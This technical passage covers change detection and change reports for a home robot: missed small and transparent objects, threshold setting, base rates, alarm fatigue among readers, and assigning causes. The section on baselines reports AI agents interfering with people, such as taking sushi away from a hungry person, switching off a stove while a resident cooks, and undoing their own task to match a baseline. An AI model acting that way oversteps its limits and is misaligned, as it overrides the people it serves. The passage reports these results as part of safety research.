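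The instructions would still be useful in the tea kitchen, where "hang the towel on the oven rail" is more practical than a pair of coordinates. But the system should generate them only for changes that nobody wanted, or it would send the mug back to the draining rack. For the milk and the battery, the system needs another source of information, because the before capture doesn't show where they came from.

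## Changes that the comparison misses

The comparison misses some changes, and no single remedy would catch them all. For example, a closer look would reveal a battery on the floor, but not which of several identical cans has moved. The table lists the main causes and four possible remedies. With continuous recording, the robot keeps filming between the two captures. With a lower threshold, the report includes changes supported by weaker evidence.

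| Cause | Example | Closer view | Another sensor | Continuous recording | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small size | Battery on the floor | Yes | Unlikely | If the camera is near when it falls | Only if the detector scored it |
| Same shape | Emptied glass | Partly | Weighing it | Yes | Rarely |
| Change of state | Drawer ajar, hob knob turned | Yes, from the right side | The appliance's own reading | Yes | Sometimes |
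| Identical objects | Swapped cans | No | No | Yes | No |
| Transparent object | Drinking glass on the floor | Partly | Touch | If it shows the glass being put down | Rarely |
| Clear liquid | Water on tiles | From several angles | Perhaps a thermal camera | If it shows the spill | Sometimes |
| Closed container | Spatula left in the oven | No | A camera inside | If the robot opened it | No |

### Small objects

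In one cluttered scene from *Argos*, a battery and a marker pen disappeared between visits. Both were far from the camera, and the two visits had very different viewpoints. The network detected the change only later in the video, when the camera moved closer to the marker.

Distance determines how many pixels an object covers. The simulated camera in *Textual Scene Mapper* takes images 1,920 pixels wide, with a focal length of 14 mm and a sensor 20.955 mm wide. An object facing this camera has a width in pixels of

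1,920 × (14 / 20.955) × size / distance

A 2 cm battery is 26 pixels wide at 1 m and 6 pixels wide at 4 m. If the camera is 1 m above the floor, the battery at 4 m also looks flattened and is only 2 or 3 pixels high.

Many networks then shrink the image. Xie and colleagues use images 518 pixels wide for their 3D reconstruction, and Argos was trained at a resolution of 256. The table shows the battery's width in pixels at each size.

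| Distance | Original, 1,920 pixels wide | Reduced to 518 | Reduced to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 51 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 m | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 m | 6 | 2 | 1 |

At 1 m, the original image contains far more detail than the network receives, so the robot can see more detail without moving closer by cropping the stored image before shrinking it. Xie and colleagues suggest adapting the crop to the object's size when their VLM checks a candidate, but this only helps with objects that are already candidates. To find the battery, the software would have to search the whole floor at full resolution, which takes about 16 crops of 518 by 294 pixels per image.

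Published scores give little information about objects this small. Xie and colleagues found 69% of large objects, 54% of medium ones and 26% of small ones, but their test excludes any object that fills less than 0.3% of every image. The battery would count only if the camera described above came within 29 cm of it.

GS-POOL leaves out the smallest quarter of its objects because they have too few blobs to provide reliable evidence. In a kitchen with 60 objects, about 15 get no decision, however good the photographs are. Close-ups would give a small object such as a battery more blobs, but to be included it would still need more than many of the other objects have. Lowering the reporting threshold can't help, because the battery never gets a score. Keren-Gil and colleagues found that moderate changes to the size limit made little difference to their results. A designer could therefore lower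 the limit, although pixel scores are a weak guide to how well the method would work for batteries.

### A glass emptied in place

A glass keeps its shape when someone empties it without moving it. In an example from Keren-Gil and colleagues, such a glass ranked near the middle of everything in the scene for differences in geometry and colour. It ranked higher for differences in semantics, and near the top when the software compared the models with the photographs.

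GS-POOL compares the geometry and colour of each blob with those of several nearby blobs in the other splat model and keeps the best match, to allow for drift between the two models. The glass still has blobs in the right places, so its geometry score is unremarkable. A single nearby blob of similar colour is enough for a good colour match, and that blob could belong to the rim of the glass or the tiles behind it.

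The comparison with photographs doesn't allow such a search. It scores each pixel of a rendered view against the same pixel of the photograph:

difference = 0.8 × colour error + 0.2 × structural dissimilarity

The software then assigns each pixel's difference to the blobs that produced it, in proportion to their rendering weights. Suppose the glass held orange juice, and the new photograph shows white tiles through it. A colour error of 0.35 and a dissimilarity of 0.4 give a difference of 0.36. An unchanged kettle with values of 0.03 and 0.05 has a difference of about 0.03, less than a tenth as much.

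The photographs alone are less accurate, with a mean IoU of 0.468 on PASLCD compared with 0.751 for the full method. Another weakness is that GS-POOL chooses its unchanged reference objects by geometry alone, so the emptied glass can become one of them. With 49 reference objects, the glass's lowest possible p could then rise from 0.02 to 0.04, because its counterpart in the other model may score just as high.

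Comparing images cannot reveal whether an opaque milk carton is full or empty, because it looks the same either way. A robot with a force sensor could tell by weighing the carton while lifting it.

### Drawers, knobs and lamps

A drawer that is 3 cm ajar looks almost closed from the front. The only difference is that its front panel is 3 cm nearer to the camera, or 0.015 on SceneDiff's scale. If the feature similarity is 0.95 and the best matching region has a similarity of 0.98, the total score is 0.015 + 0.025 + 0.002, or about 0.04, compared with 0.41 for the mug's empty place. A threshold low enough to detect the drawer would probably also flag many alignment errors as changes. From 1 m above, however, the gap is 38 pixels wide in the full-size image, so a better camera angle helps more than a lower threshold.

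A round hob knob keeps its outline when someone turns it, and only the mark on it moves. A camera that records a 2 mm wide mark as 3 pixels across at 1 m records it as 9 pixels across at 30 cm. The robot should therefore photograph the knobs up close before and after the task. A connected hob could also report its own setting.

Argos only sometimes detects that a laptop has been turned on or off, which the researchers attribute to a lack of such changes in their training data. They say future datasets should also cover changes in lighting and bottles being emptied.

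Switching a lamp on or off is also hard to detect because it changes how everything around it looks, and change detectors try to ignore lighting. The prompt in *StateScribe* excludes lighting changes altogether, so a lower threshold can't recover them. It also describes a false positive as 100 times worse than a miss.

Checking each fixture's state explicitly works better than relying on a general description. *Textual Scene Mapper* tested this in ten simulated kitchens and bedrooms. In each room, one door, drawer, lid or lamp changed state and the camera moved. Gemini described the images in text, then compared the descriptions without seeing the images. With free-form descriptions, it found nine of the ten changes but made 255 false entries across 20 comparisons, ten of which involved no change. Adding a list of fixtures with states such as "open" or "closed" let it find all ten changes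 and cut the false entries to 71.

That is still more than three false entries per comparison. When the camera angle changed a lot, most false entries came from objects that left the view, which changed their state from known to "unknown". A simple software rule could remove these. The test included no knobs and only two states per fixture, so it gives little idea of how the method would handle a barely open drawer.

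### Identical cans

Wu and colleagues point out that if one can takes the place of an identical one, the captures can look as if only one can had moved. SceneDiff reports that simpler explanation, and no detector, whatever its threshold, can distinguish the two cases using the captures alone.

A closer view helps tell the cans apart only if it reveals a difference between them, such as a dent. Otherwise, the robot needs a recording of the movement. Most safety checks require only the cans' current positions, but it matters which object is which if, for example, two glasses look the same and one has held a cleaning product.

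Identical objects can also hide a removal, as on the shop shelves that misled Xie and colleagues' VLM. Suppose the robot takes the front mug from a row, and an identical one stands 10 cm behind it. The depth difference is 0.05 on SceneDiff's scale. If the appearance similarity is 0.9 and the region match is perfect, the total score is 0.10, about a quarter of the score for removing a mug with only tiles behind it.

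Wu and colleagues found this kind of failure in 11 of their 200 everyday video pairs, in large, cluttered scenes with repeated items. Checking each place with a VLM helps, as in Xie and colleagues' method, which had an F1 of 39% in shops, compared with 14% for SceneDiff. In a kitchen, the robot could also view the row of mugs from above and count them. *StateScribe* would not report a difference in the count, because its prompt excludes changes that affect only the number of objects.

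### Glass, mirrors and water

Glass can cause errors in both depth sensors and geometry networks. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), a depth sensor may return no value for a glass surface, or a wrong value that appears valid. *Glass Surface Detection Grounded in 3D Visual Geometry* (2026) found that the geometry network VGGT often reconstructs the objects behind glass and leaves out the glass.

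A missing depth value is safer than a wrong one, because the software can mark the place as unknown, whereas a wrong value can make an occupied place look empty. If the robot leaves a drinking glass on the floor and the camera measures the depth of the cupboard behind it, the comparison finds no difference in depth, so lowering the threshold won't help. The glass may still show up in the colour images through its highlights and the way it distorts the background, and a closer view makes these easier to see.

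*GHOST* (2026) repaints transparent objects in the images as if they were opaque before passing the images to a geometry network, which allowed networks to reconstruct the objects' surfaces. However, the method first needs an outline of each transparent object, and the tests measured reconstruction quality, not whether it improved change detection.

Splat models designed for transparent objects also make mistakes. *ClearForm* (2026) once covered the top of an open transparent container with a surface that wasn't there. In a kitchen, an error like this could hide that someone had taken the lid off a jar. Glass-fronted cupboards are also difficult. When *Depth-Guided Video Object Counting in Crowded Scenes* (2026) counted drinks behind glass doors, distorted depth made it miss some objects and count others twice.

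Mirrors can also cause errors. In one example from *FoundSurface* (2026), a mirror and transparent glass on a wall led VGGT to produce incorrect 3D points, which made the whole reconstruction method fail. A polished oven door might have a similar effect, so the robot should not rely on views that are mostly reflections.

Clear water on tiles is probably the hardest visible change to detect because it has almost no height and little colour of its own. If SAM 2 doesn't outline the puddle as a separate object, GS-POOL's later steps can't recover it. The clearest sign of water is often a reflection, but reflections move with the camera, so MV-3DCD's rule against differences that appear from only a few angles could remove a puddle. The overall scores on PASLCD don't show how often a method misses spills.

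To detect a spill, the robot could film the floor from several angles and keep the frames that show a reflection, instead of averaging the reflection out. A thermal camera might reveal hot tea but would be less useful for water that has cooled to floor temperature. If the robot films itself pouring, it may record the spill as it happens.

### Behind closed doors

If the robot leaves a plastic spatula in the oven and closes the door, neither capture contains any evidence of it, so sharper images and lower detection thresholds can't help.

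The report should list the inside of the oven as unknown. *Textual Scene Mapper* proposes a related rule that the software must not delete a recorded object just because its state has become unknown. For example, if the milk goes back into the fridge and the door closes, the milk stays in the record.

Listing every cupboard as unknown would make the report long and not very useful. The robot can instead focus on the containers it opened during the task, and record the inside of each one again just before closing it. This would detect the spatula, but not something the resident put in the oven while the robot was elsewhere. Unless the oven has a camera inside, the robot would have to open the door again to find it.

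## Setting the threshold for reporting a change

Lowering the threshold adds some missed changes to the report, but it also adds more phantom changes. In the tea kitchen, 53 of the 60 objects haven't changed, and each of them could produce a false entry.

### False entries from 53 unchanged objects

Xu and colleagues tested their detector, FOCUS, in two simulated warehouses on visits when nothing had changed. It wrongly flagged 10.3% of the objects in the smaller warehouse and 3.2% in the larger one. The table applies both rates to the kitchen and to a house with 1,000 objects. In each case, seven objects have changed and the detector finds all seven.

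| Scene | False-alarm rate | False entries | All entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 53 unchanged objects | 10.3% | 5.5 | 12.5 | 56% |
| Kitchen, 53 unchanged objects | 3.2% | 1.7 | 8.7 | 80% |
| House, 993 unchanged objects | 10.3% | 102 | 109 | 6% |
| House, 993 unchanged objects | 3.2% | 32 | 39 | 18% |

The detector is equally good in both places, but real changes are much rarer in the house. To limit the house report to one false entry, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

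The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the event is. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites an extreme example from computer security, a large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

The same effect appears in the FOCUS results. On visits with replaced objects, the large warehouse had a lower false-alarm rate than the small one (5.4% versus 9.2%) but also much lower precision (0.39 versus 0.73). These figures correspond to about 88 false and 56 correct detections in the large warehouse, and about 10 false and 27 correct in the small one. FOCUS also missed more replacements in the large warehouse, but finding all 82 would have raised precision to only 0.48.

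The simplest remedy is to compare only the rooms where the robot has been. This removes hundreds of possible false entries without raising the threshold for anything the robot could have touched.

### Weighing a false entry against a miss

Suppose the software estimates that an object has changed with probability p. If it reports the object, the entry is false with probability 1 − p, at a cost C_false in the reader's time and trust. If it leaves the object out, it misses a real change with probability p, at a cost C_miss. Reporting is cheaper on average when

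(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a cushion on the floor is twice as bad as a false entry, the threshold is 1/3. If missing a button battery is 1,000 times as bad, it is about 0.001. These ratios are invented, and real ones have to come from the hazard ranking. The prompt in *StateScribe* weights a false positive 100 times as heavily as a miss, which implies a threshold of 0.99.

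The software often can't determine whether something is a battery. If a small round mark on the floor has a 20% chance of being a new object, and a new object of that size has a 5% chance of being a battery, then the mark has a 1% chance of being a new battery. That is ten times the threshold for batteries, so the report should include the mark. It should not include a cushion with the same 20% chance of having moved, because the threshold for cushions is higher.

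The rule works only if p is calibrated, so that about one in five candidates with p = 0.2 has really changed. The raw score from a detector or a VLM may not be calibrated. The rule also counts every false entry as equally bad, although the tenth may be worse than the first if the reader has begun to skip entries. At a threshold of 0.001, a candidate that only just qualifies is almost certainly harmless, so a floor with many marks could fill the report. The robot can avoid this by photographing the doubtful marks up close before it involves the resident.

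### How FOCUS updates its belief

For each object in its map, FOCUS keeps three probabilities that add up to 1: that the object has persisted, that another object has replaced it, and that it is gone. Each new frame provides two measurements.

The *depth difference* is the median, over the object's pixels, of the expected depth minus the measured depth. A large negative value means that the camera can see past the kettle's old place. SceneDiff subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed. If another kettle of the same shape now stands there, the difference is close to zero, as it would be if nothing had changed.

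The *appearance difference* can separate those two cases. To compute it, FOCUS renders the old kettle from the camera's current position and takes 1 minus the structural similarity between the rendering and the new image. It leaves out the pixels along the object's outline, where renderings are least reliable.

Renderings are never perfect, so even an unchanged kettle has some appearance difference. FOCUS therefore stores the usual value and spread of this difference for each object. A change in exposure affects all the visible objects at once, so FOCUS also calculates an offset from all of them and subtracts it from every frame.

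The software then calculates how likely the two measurements are in each state. If the kettle has persisted, both should be near their usual values. If another kettle has replaced it, only the appearance should differ. If it is gone, the appearance should differ and the camera should see through to something behind. The update is

new belief ∝ old belief × (likelihood of appearance × likelihood of depth)^w

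where w is the weight of the frame, and the three results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the resident has swapped the kettle for a similar one. In this invented example, each frame's appearance is five times as likely if there has been a change, and its depth is ten times as likely if something still stands in the same place. The three frames come from different directions, so each has a weight of 1.

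| Frames | Persisted | Replaced | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2 | 42% | 58% | 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 87% | 0% |

FOCUS also moves the belief slightly back toward its starting values between observations, so that old evidence fades. The example leaves this out.

Unlike the persistence filter, FOCUS gives less weight to repeated views that may share the same error. It groups viewing directions into bins and gives the nth frame in a bin the weight

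w = √n − √(n − 1)

The first four weights are 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, so four frames count as two and 100 frames count as ten. If all three frames in the example came from one direction, the probability of a replacement would be 47% instead of 87%. A robot that stays in front of a reflection keeps gathering evidence, so it can still become confident of a false change, but the discount slows this down. A separate cap limits how far a single frame can shift the belief toward a change.

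The three states cover only objects that are already in the map. FOCUS detects new objects with the same steps that built the map, so the milk and the battery would not go through this calculation. A complete change report needs a separate threshold for new objects.

### A threshold from a session without changes

To reach a decision, FOCUS combines the three probabilities into one number:

L = ln[(replaced + removed) / persisted]

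L is 0 when a change is as likely as not, and about 1.9 after the third frame in the example. If the probabilities were exact, the cost rule would put the threshold at ln(C_false / C_miss). FOCUS instead measures how often its own errors produce a high L.

After building the map, FOCUS replays the recording from the first visit as if it were a new visit. Nothing can have changed, so every difference comes from the rendering or the sensors. FOCUS uses half of the frames to find each object's usual values. From the other half, it takes the highest L that each object reaches and sets the threshold so that only an accepted share of the objects exceed it. The before capture of the kitchen shows 58 objects, so with an accepted share of 5%, about three would exceed the threshold.

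This calibration needs no labelled examples and no assumptions about which objects are unchanged, whereas GS-POOL relies on such assumptions when it sets its threshold from the two captures it is comparing. But the replay has the same route and lighting as the map, so it can underestimate the errors on a later visit. A single kitchen also has too few objects for a strict setting, because one object out of 58 is already 1.7%. The robot could solve both problems by recording the kitchen several times, on different routes and in different light, while nobody touches anything.

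With a single threshold, the robot accepts the same share of false alarms for dangerous objects, such as knives, as for harmless ones, such as cushions. Suppose five of the 53 unchanged objects are dangerous. If the robot accepts false alarms on 10% of these and on 0.5% of the other 48, the report has about 0.7 false entries on average, compared with 1.7 if it accepts 3.2% for every object. This lowers the threshold for dangerous objects and still shortens the report, but it raises the threshold for harmless objects, so the report misses more of their real changes.

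### FOCUS in simulated and real warehouses

The table compares FOCUS with two other systems in the simulated warehouses. False alarms are the share of objects wrongly flagged when nothing had changed, and F1 measures how well each system detected objects that had been replaced with similar ones. DynamicGSG ran out of memory in the large warehouse.

| System | False alarms, small | False alarms, large | F1, small | F1, large |
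|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 10.3% | 3.2% | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Bogenberger and colleagues | 33.8% | 14.6% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| DynamicGSG | 55.9% | – | 0.30 | – |

DynamicGSG deletes an object as soon as its similarity falls below a fixed limit in a single frame, which explains why it flagged more than half of the unchanged objects. Removing the exposure offset from FOCUS lowered F1 by 0.39 to 0.46 in the small warehouse and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the large one. Removing the discount for repeated views changed F1 by at most 0.05. Simulated images contain few of the rendering errors that the discount is meant to handle, so its value in a real kitchen is still uncertain.

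Real removals caused some of the false alarms. When a box disappears, the camera sees sides of neighbouring boxes that the map never recorded, and FOCUS may flag those boxes too. In the small warehouse, the false-alarm rate was 15.8% on the visit with removals and 9.2% on the visit with replacements. Taking a mug off a crowded draining rack could similarly cause false alarms on the plates behind it.

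Xu and colleagues also tested FOCUS, without retuning it by hand, on recordings from a real warehouse where boxes or fences had been removed. F1 was between 0.75 and 0.85 and false-alarm rates were between 0.7% and 7.5%, measured over small cubes of space rather than whole objects. Overall, FOCUS found 75% of the removed cubes, compared with 76% in the simulated warehouses. The researchers attribute the slightly lower recall to camera drift and noisy depth, which made unchanged objects look more different during the replay and so raised the threshold.

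With this kind of calibration, sensor noise causes missed changes instead of false alarms. A noisy recording can therefore produce a short report that omits the smaller changes. The report should include the size of the smallest change that the current threshold can detect, so that the reader can tell whether a report is short because little changed in the kitchen or because the recording was noisy.

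### How people respond to false alarms

The acceptable number of false entries depends on what readers do with them. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tasks, hospitals and air traffic control, where researchers have looked for a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in which 256 people inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant with the help of an alarm, while also doing other work. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was real. When half or more of the alarms were false, 16 of 35 people ignored over 90% of all alarms. When only 10% or 30% were false, 16 of 21 people responded to nearly all of them.

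In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students a tracking task and a gauge to monitor. When the gauge showed a fault, students took an average of 1.91 seconds to respond with an aid that produced many false alarms, 0.88 seconds with an aid that missed many faults, and 0.82 seconds with no aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid also tracked less accurately while it was silent, which suggests that they no longer trusted its silence. All the students could catch an aid's misses by reading the gauge, but a resident whose report omits the battery may have no reason to look at the floor.

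Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care require any action, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) had 30 nurses and nursing assistants care for mannequins in a simulator. Half of them got 18 alarms and addressed 68.9%. The other half got 11, because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action, and addressed 86.7%. Part of the increase may come from removing alarms that people would have skipped anyway, but errors also fell, from 9.5% of the addressed alarms to 2.6%.

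In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders that 112 clinicians received from an electronic records system. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are associations from existing records, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of them.

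### Evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect

Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders over time and found no steady decline in acceptance. Clinicians responded less when they got more reminders at once, but they didn't seem to tire of a reminder just because it had been around for months.

Air traffic controllers can tolerate many false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar data around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to real ones. Controllers often acted before the alert because they were watching the aircraft themselves. When controllers don't respond to an alert, it isn't always neglect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts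 got no response, and that many of them were very brief.

Nurses also choose which alarms to answer. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) covers nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten infants in a neonatal unit. When the nurse was outside the room, only 26% of the alarms led a nurse to come in within 90 seconds. But the odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low oxygen, and nurses came faster to unstable infants. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) describes a video study of 38 nurses at a children's hospital. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were critical, and nurses answered those in about a minute on average. They were slower at the end of the workday, so fatigue still had an effect.

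Even imperfect warnings can help. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, despite false-alarm rates above 20%.

The other experiments by Manzey and colleagues help explain these mixed results. In the second, 80 people could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds. In the groups where 70% or 90% of the alarms were false, nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and most people checked nearly every one. Making each check take almost twice as long made little difference. When the researchers added a third task, however, three of the 12 people with 90% false alarms ignored nearly all of their alarms. Checking also reduced how much people did in their other task. Where at least half of the alarms were false, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 when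 they couldn't check.

A resident can check each entry in a change report against its pair of pictures. If the report lists a new towel on the hob but both pictures show the hob bare, the resident can dismiss the entry in a few seconds, so a few false entries may do little harm. Repeating an entry that the resident has already dismissed is riskier. Timing also matters, since doctors in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed alerts that appeared while they were opening a patient's chart for another purpose. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting a warning as a raised risk instead of a prediction that can turn out wrong. For an uncertain entry, "Possible battery under the drawer, please check" is therefore better than "Battery under the drawer."

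### Measuring a change report

Three measures cover most of what matters to the reader. The first is the average number of *false entries per task*. Unlike a false-alarm rate, it reflects the room's size, and a designer can compare it directly with the number of entries a resident is willing to check.

The second is *recall by hazard class*. A detector that finds everything in the tea kitchen except the battery has an overall recall of 86%, but its recall for small objects that a child could swallow is zero. Tests should therefore include enough dangerous changes of each kind to measure recall separately for every class.

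The third is *silence on no-change controls*, the share of unchanged captures that produce an empty report. If false alarms were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% per object would produce an empty report for only 14% of unchanged kitchens with 60 objects. Reaching 90% would require a rate of about 0.18%. Errors from poor alignment tend to come in groups, so the real share of empty reports could be higher than this calculation suggests. Xie and colleagues' trained system produced empty reports for 93% of controls with differing views. A detector that never reports anything would score 100%, so this measure is useful only alongside recall.

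Average precision (AP) can't replace these measures because it measures how well a detector ranks changes, not which ones it reports. A detector that ranks seven real changes above 100 phantom ones has a perfect AP of 1.0, but the resident could still get a report with 107 entries if the threshold is too low. AP is also undefined on a no-change control, because its formula divides by the number of real changes, which is zero.

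IoU over pixels has a similar gap. On a control, a detector scores 0 whether it wrongly marks one pixel or a whole wall. Large objects also dominate the score. If only the towel and the battery have changed, and the towel covers 100 times as many pixels, a detector that outlines the towel perfectly but misses the battery scores 0.99.

Measured precision can depend heavily on what is counted. In FOCUS, precision for replacements in the large warehouse was 0.62 when counted by small cubes of space but 0.39 when counted by object, probably in part because the falsely flagged objects were smaller than the correctly flagged ones. Precision by object is the relevant measure here because a resident reads one entry per object.

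## Working out whether the robot caused a change

The captures from before and after the tea task show what changed in between, but not who or what changed it. In half an hour, a resident may move a chair, a cat may walk along the counter and a draught may blow a towel off its rail. Ice melts and tea cools without anyone touching them. If the kettle is now at the counter edge, the captures don't show whether the robot's elbow or the cat pushed it there.

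The system has to infer that the robot caused a change. That inference depends on what the system compares the final room with and on evidence from the time between the captures.

### The room at the start, or the room without the robot

A baseline is the state of the room that counts as "no effect". One choice is the room as it was at the start, which the before capture shows. Another is the room as it would have been at the end if the robot had done nothing.

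Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare these choices for software agents that learn by maximising a reward. To discourage side effects, they subtract a penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

where β sets how heavily side effects count. The two baselines disagree about several things that could happen in a kitchen.

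| What happened | Compared with the start | Compared with a robot that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The resident moved a chair | Different | Same |
| The resident left milk out before the task, and it warmed | Different | Same |
| The robot left milk out, and it warmed | Different | Different |
| The robot stopped a glass from rolling off the table | Same | Different |

If the baseline is the room as it was when the robot started, a chair that the resident moved counts as a change the robot caused. A robot penalized for such changes might put the chair back or stop the resident from moving it. Krakovna and colleagues tested three penalties in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With two of them, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the person from eating it, even though this didn't help it reach its goal.

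More realistic simulations show similar interference without any such penalty. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark for robots in homes with connected devices, an agent based on the Gemma model switched off the stove in seven of eight homes while a resident was cooking.

With the do-nothing baseline, the chair doesn't count against the robot, but the robot can be rewarded for undoing its task. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that was carrying it to destruction. It then put the vase back, to match what would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the scene at each step with how it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

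The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects such as milk warming on the counter. When the robot puts the carton down, the milk is still cold. A step later, the carton is already out, so the milk would warm even if the robot did nothing more. The solution is to compare two predictions at the moment the robot puts the carton down, one with the milk on the counter and one with it still in the fridge. A change report has the same problem if the after capture is taken only a minute later, because the carton's position is then the only sign that the milk will warm.

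"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent would escape blame for spilling coffee in the car. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I do that?*, instead compare what happened with what normally happens, which they define as the average over the actions the agent could have taken:

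controlled effect = observed effect − average effect over all possible actions

The network learned to distinguish an agent's own movement from that of a randomly moving spider, and to credit the agent with pushing boxes and switching on distant lights. These tests used simple video games, where the network could learn from 500,000 examples.

The starting room is the better baseline for finding changes in a change report, because it is on record and the comparison includes hazards from any source. Assigning causes works better with a comparison to the room as it would have been without the robot, but nobody can record that room, because a task in a real kitchen happens only once. Krakovna and colleagues calculated it with a perfect model of their grid worlds. Simulators can also run the same episode twice. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses paired runs in which the robot's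 actions are identical until one run receives an added event.

Even a good guess at what the resident would have done alone may be wrong, because people react to robots. Patel and Chernova (2026) found in *Robots That Take Initiative* that home assistants that did well with a fixed model of a person did much worse once the simulated person adapted to them. If the resident moved a chair to let the robot through, the robot caused the change without touching it.

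### What the robot's own log shows

The robot's log covers its deliberate actions well. It shows when the gripper closed on the mug and the milk, and when the robot opened the drawer. The changes to the towel and the kettle are harder to trace to the robot because it moved them by accident.

The log also contains the path of every part of the robot, including whatever it was carrying. The base's path alone isn't enough, because the robot can disturb objects with its arm or its load. In two tasks from *LEAF* (2026), for example, a robot disturbs a neighbouring box just by lifting a bottle of ketchup. For an object that fell, the relevant distance is between the robot's path and the place the object fell from. The arm may never have come near the battery on the floor, but if the earlier scene graph showed the battery inside the drawer, opening that drawer connects the robot to it.

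Passing close to an object doesn't prove contact, so the robot should also log the forces on its arm. *CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects contact on arms that have no force sensors. It predicts the torque, or turning force, that each joint should need to move freely, and treats a large enough difference from the measured torque as contact. In tests with stacks of books, the method detected 74% of pushes with one arm and 82% with another. Detection reached 90% only for stacks that took at least 3.5 newtons to slide (about 0.9 kg of books) with the first arm and 5.5 newtons (about 1.6 kg) with the second. The method might therefore detect a push on a full kettle, but almost certainly not on a towel or a battery.

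The log can also contain false contacts. On the second arm, the detector signalled contact about 1% of the time when the arm was touching nothing, or roughly 15 to 25 seconds in half an hour of movement. Real contacts may also be hard to locate. *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025) points out that different combinations of force and contact point can produce similar torques, so a touch at the elbow may look like one at the wrist.

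Assigning a cause is much easier with exact positions. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) does this for near-collisions in a simulated hospital. A robot fails if its own movement brings it more than 5 mm closer to a person when they are less than 30 cm apart. If the person walks toward the robot, the simulator records the person as the cause. A real robot whose position estimate is off by several centimetres couldn't apply a 5 mm rule.

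### Filming the task and the people in the room

Video can show the moment of the change. The judging prompt in *RoboGrade* (2026), for example, has a VLM check a robot's video for objects that fall or tip over. The prompt's definition of these events doesn't include who caused them, so a change report would also need a question about what touched the object.

A robot's camera usually points at its work, so it may be filming a mug when the robot's elbow catches a towel off camera. Earlier and later frames can still narrow down when the towel moved. If the towel is on the rail in one frame and on the hob a minute later, the system only has to work out who was near it during that minute.

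*Lost & Found* tracks the person instead, using camera glasses that also estimate where the wearer's hands are. It marks the start of an interaction when an image model finds a hand holding something and that hand is within 10 cm of a mapped object. A change in the hand's speed helps it detect when the person puts the object down. In 96 recordings of a person moving one object, it got the end of the interaction wrong twice.

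This is good evidence that a person moved something, but weaker evidence of how far it moved. The estimated final position was off by 8.5 cm on average, about twice the distance that the kettle moved. The method also assumes that objects are rigid and stay in view, so it could fail on a towel carried under one arm. A missing record doesn't rule out the resident, who may have taken off the glasses.

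### How much a home changes anyway

The number of changes to expect from residents depends mostly on whether they are in the room. For *HD-EPIC*, Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) had nine people film all their kitchen activity for at least three days, 41 hours in total. On average, people picked up 9.2 objects a minute and put down 9.0. Many objects end up back where they started, so there are fewer lasting changes. Still, a resident at that pace would put down two objects in about 13 seconds, so a rate of two changes an hour suits someone who is mostly out of the room.

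In the same videos, 28% of moves covered 10 cm or less, so a short shift like the kettle's isn't a sign that the robot was clumsy.

The robot can learn how often objects typically move in each household, starting with the expected stay times used in the persistence filter. A mug that usually stays put for two days has a 1% chance of moving in half an hour, and a chair that usually stays put for ten days has a 0.2% chance. These rates also vary with the time of day. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) provides 60 days of simulated object movements for each of five households, based on daily routines such as breakfast and laundry. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023) uses a modified version of this dataset to test predictions in ten-minute steps, which are short enough for a tea task.

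Learned rates can fail when a routine changes. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026), three memory systems stored 426 notes about where objects went while a resident was ill. None mentioned the illness, and 133 contained the word "always".

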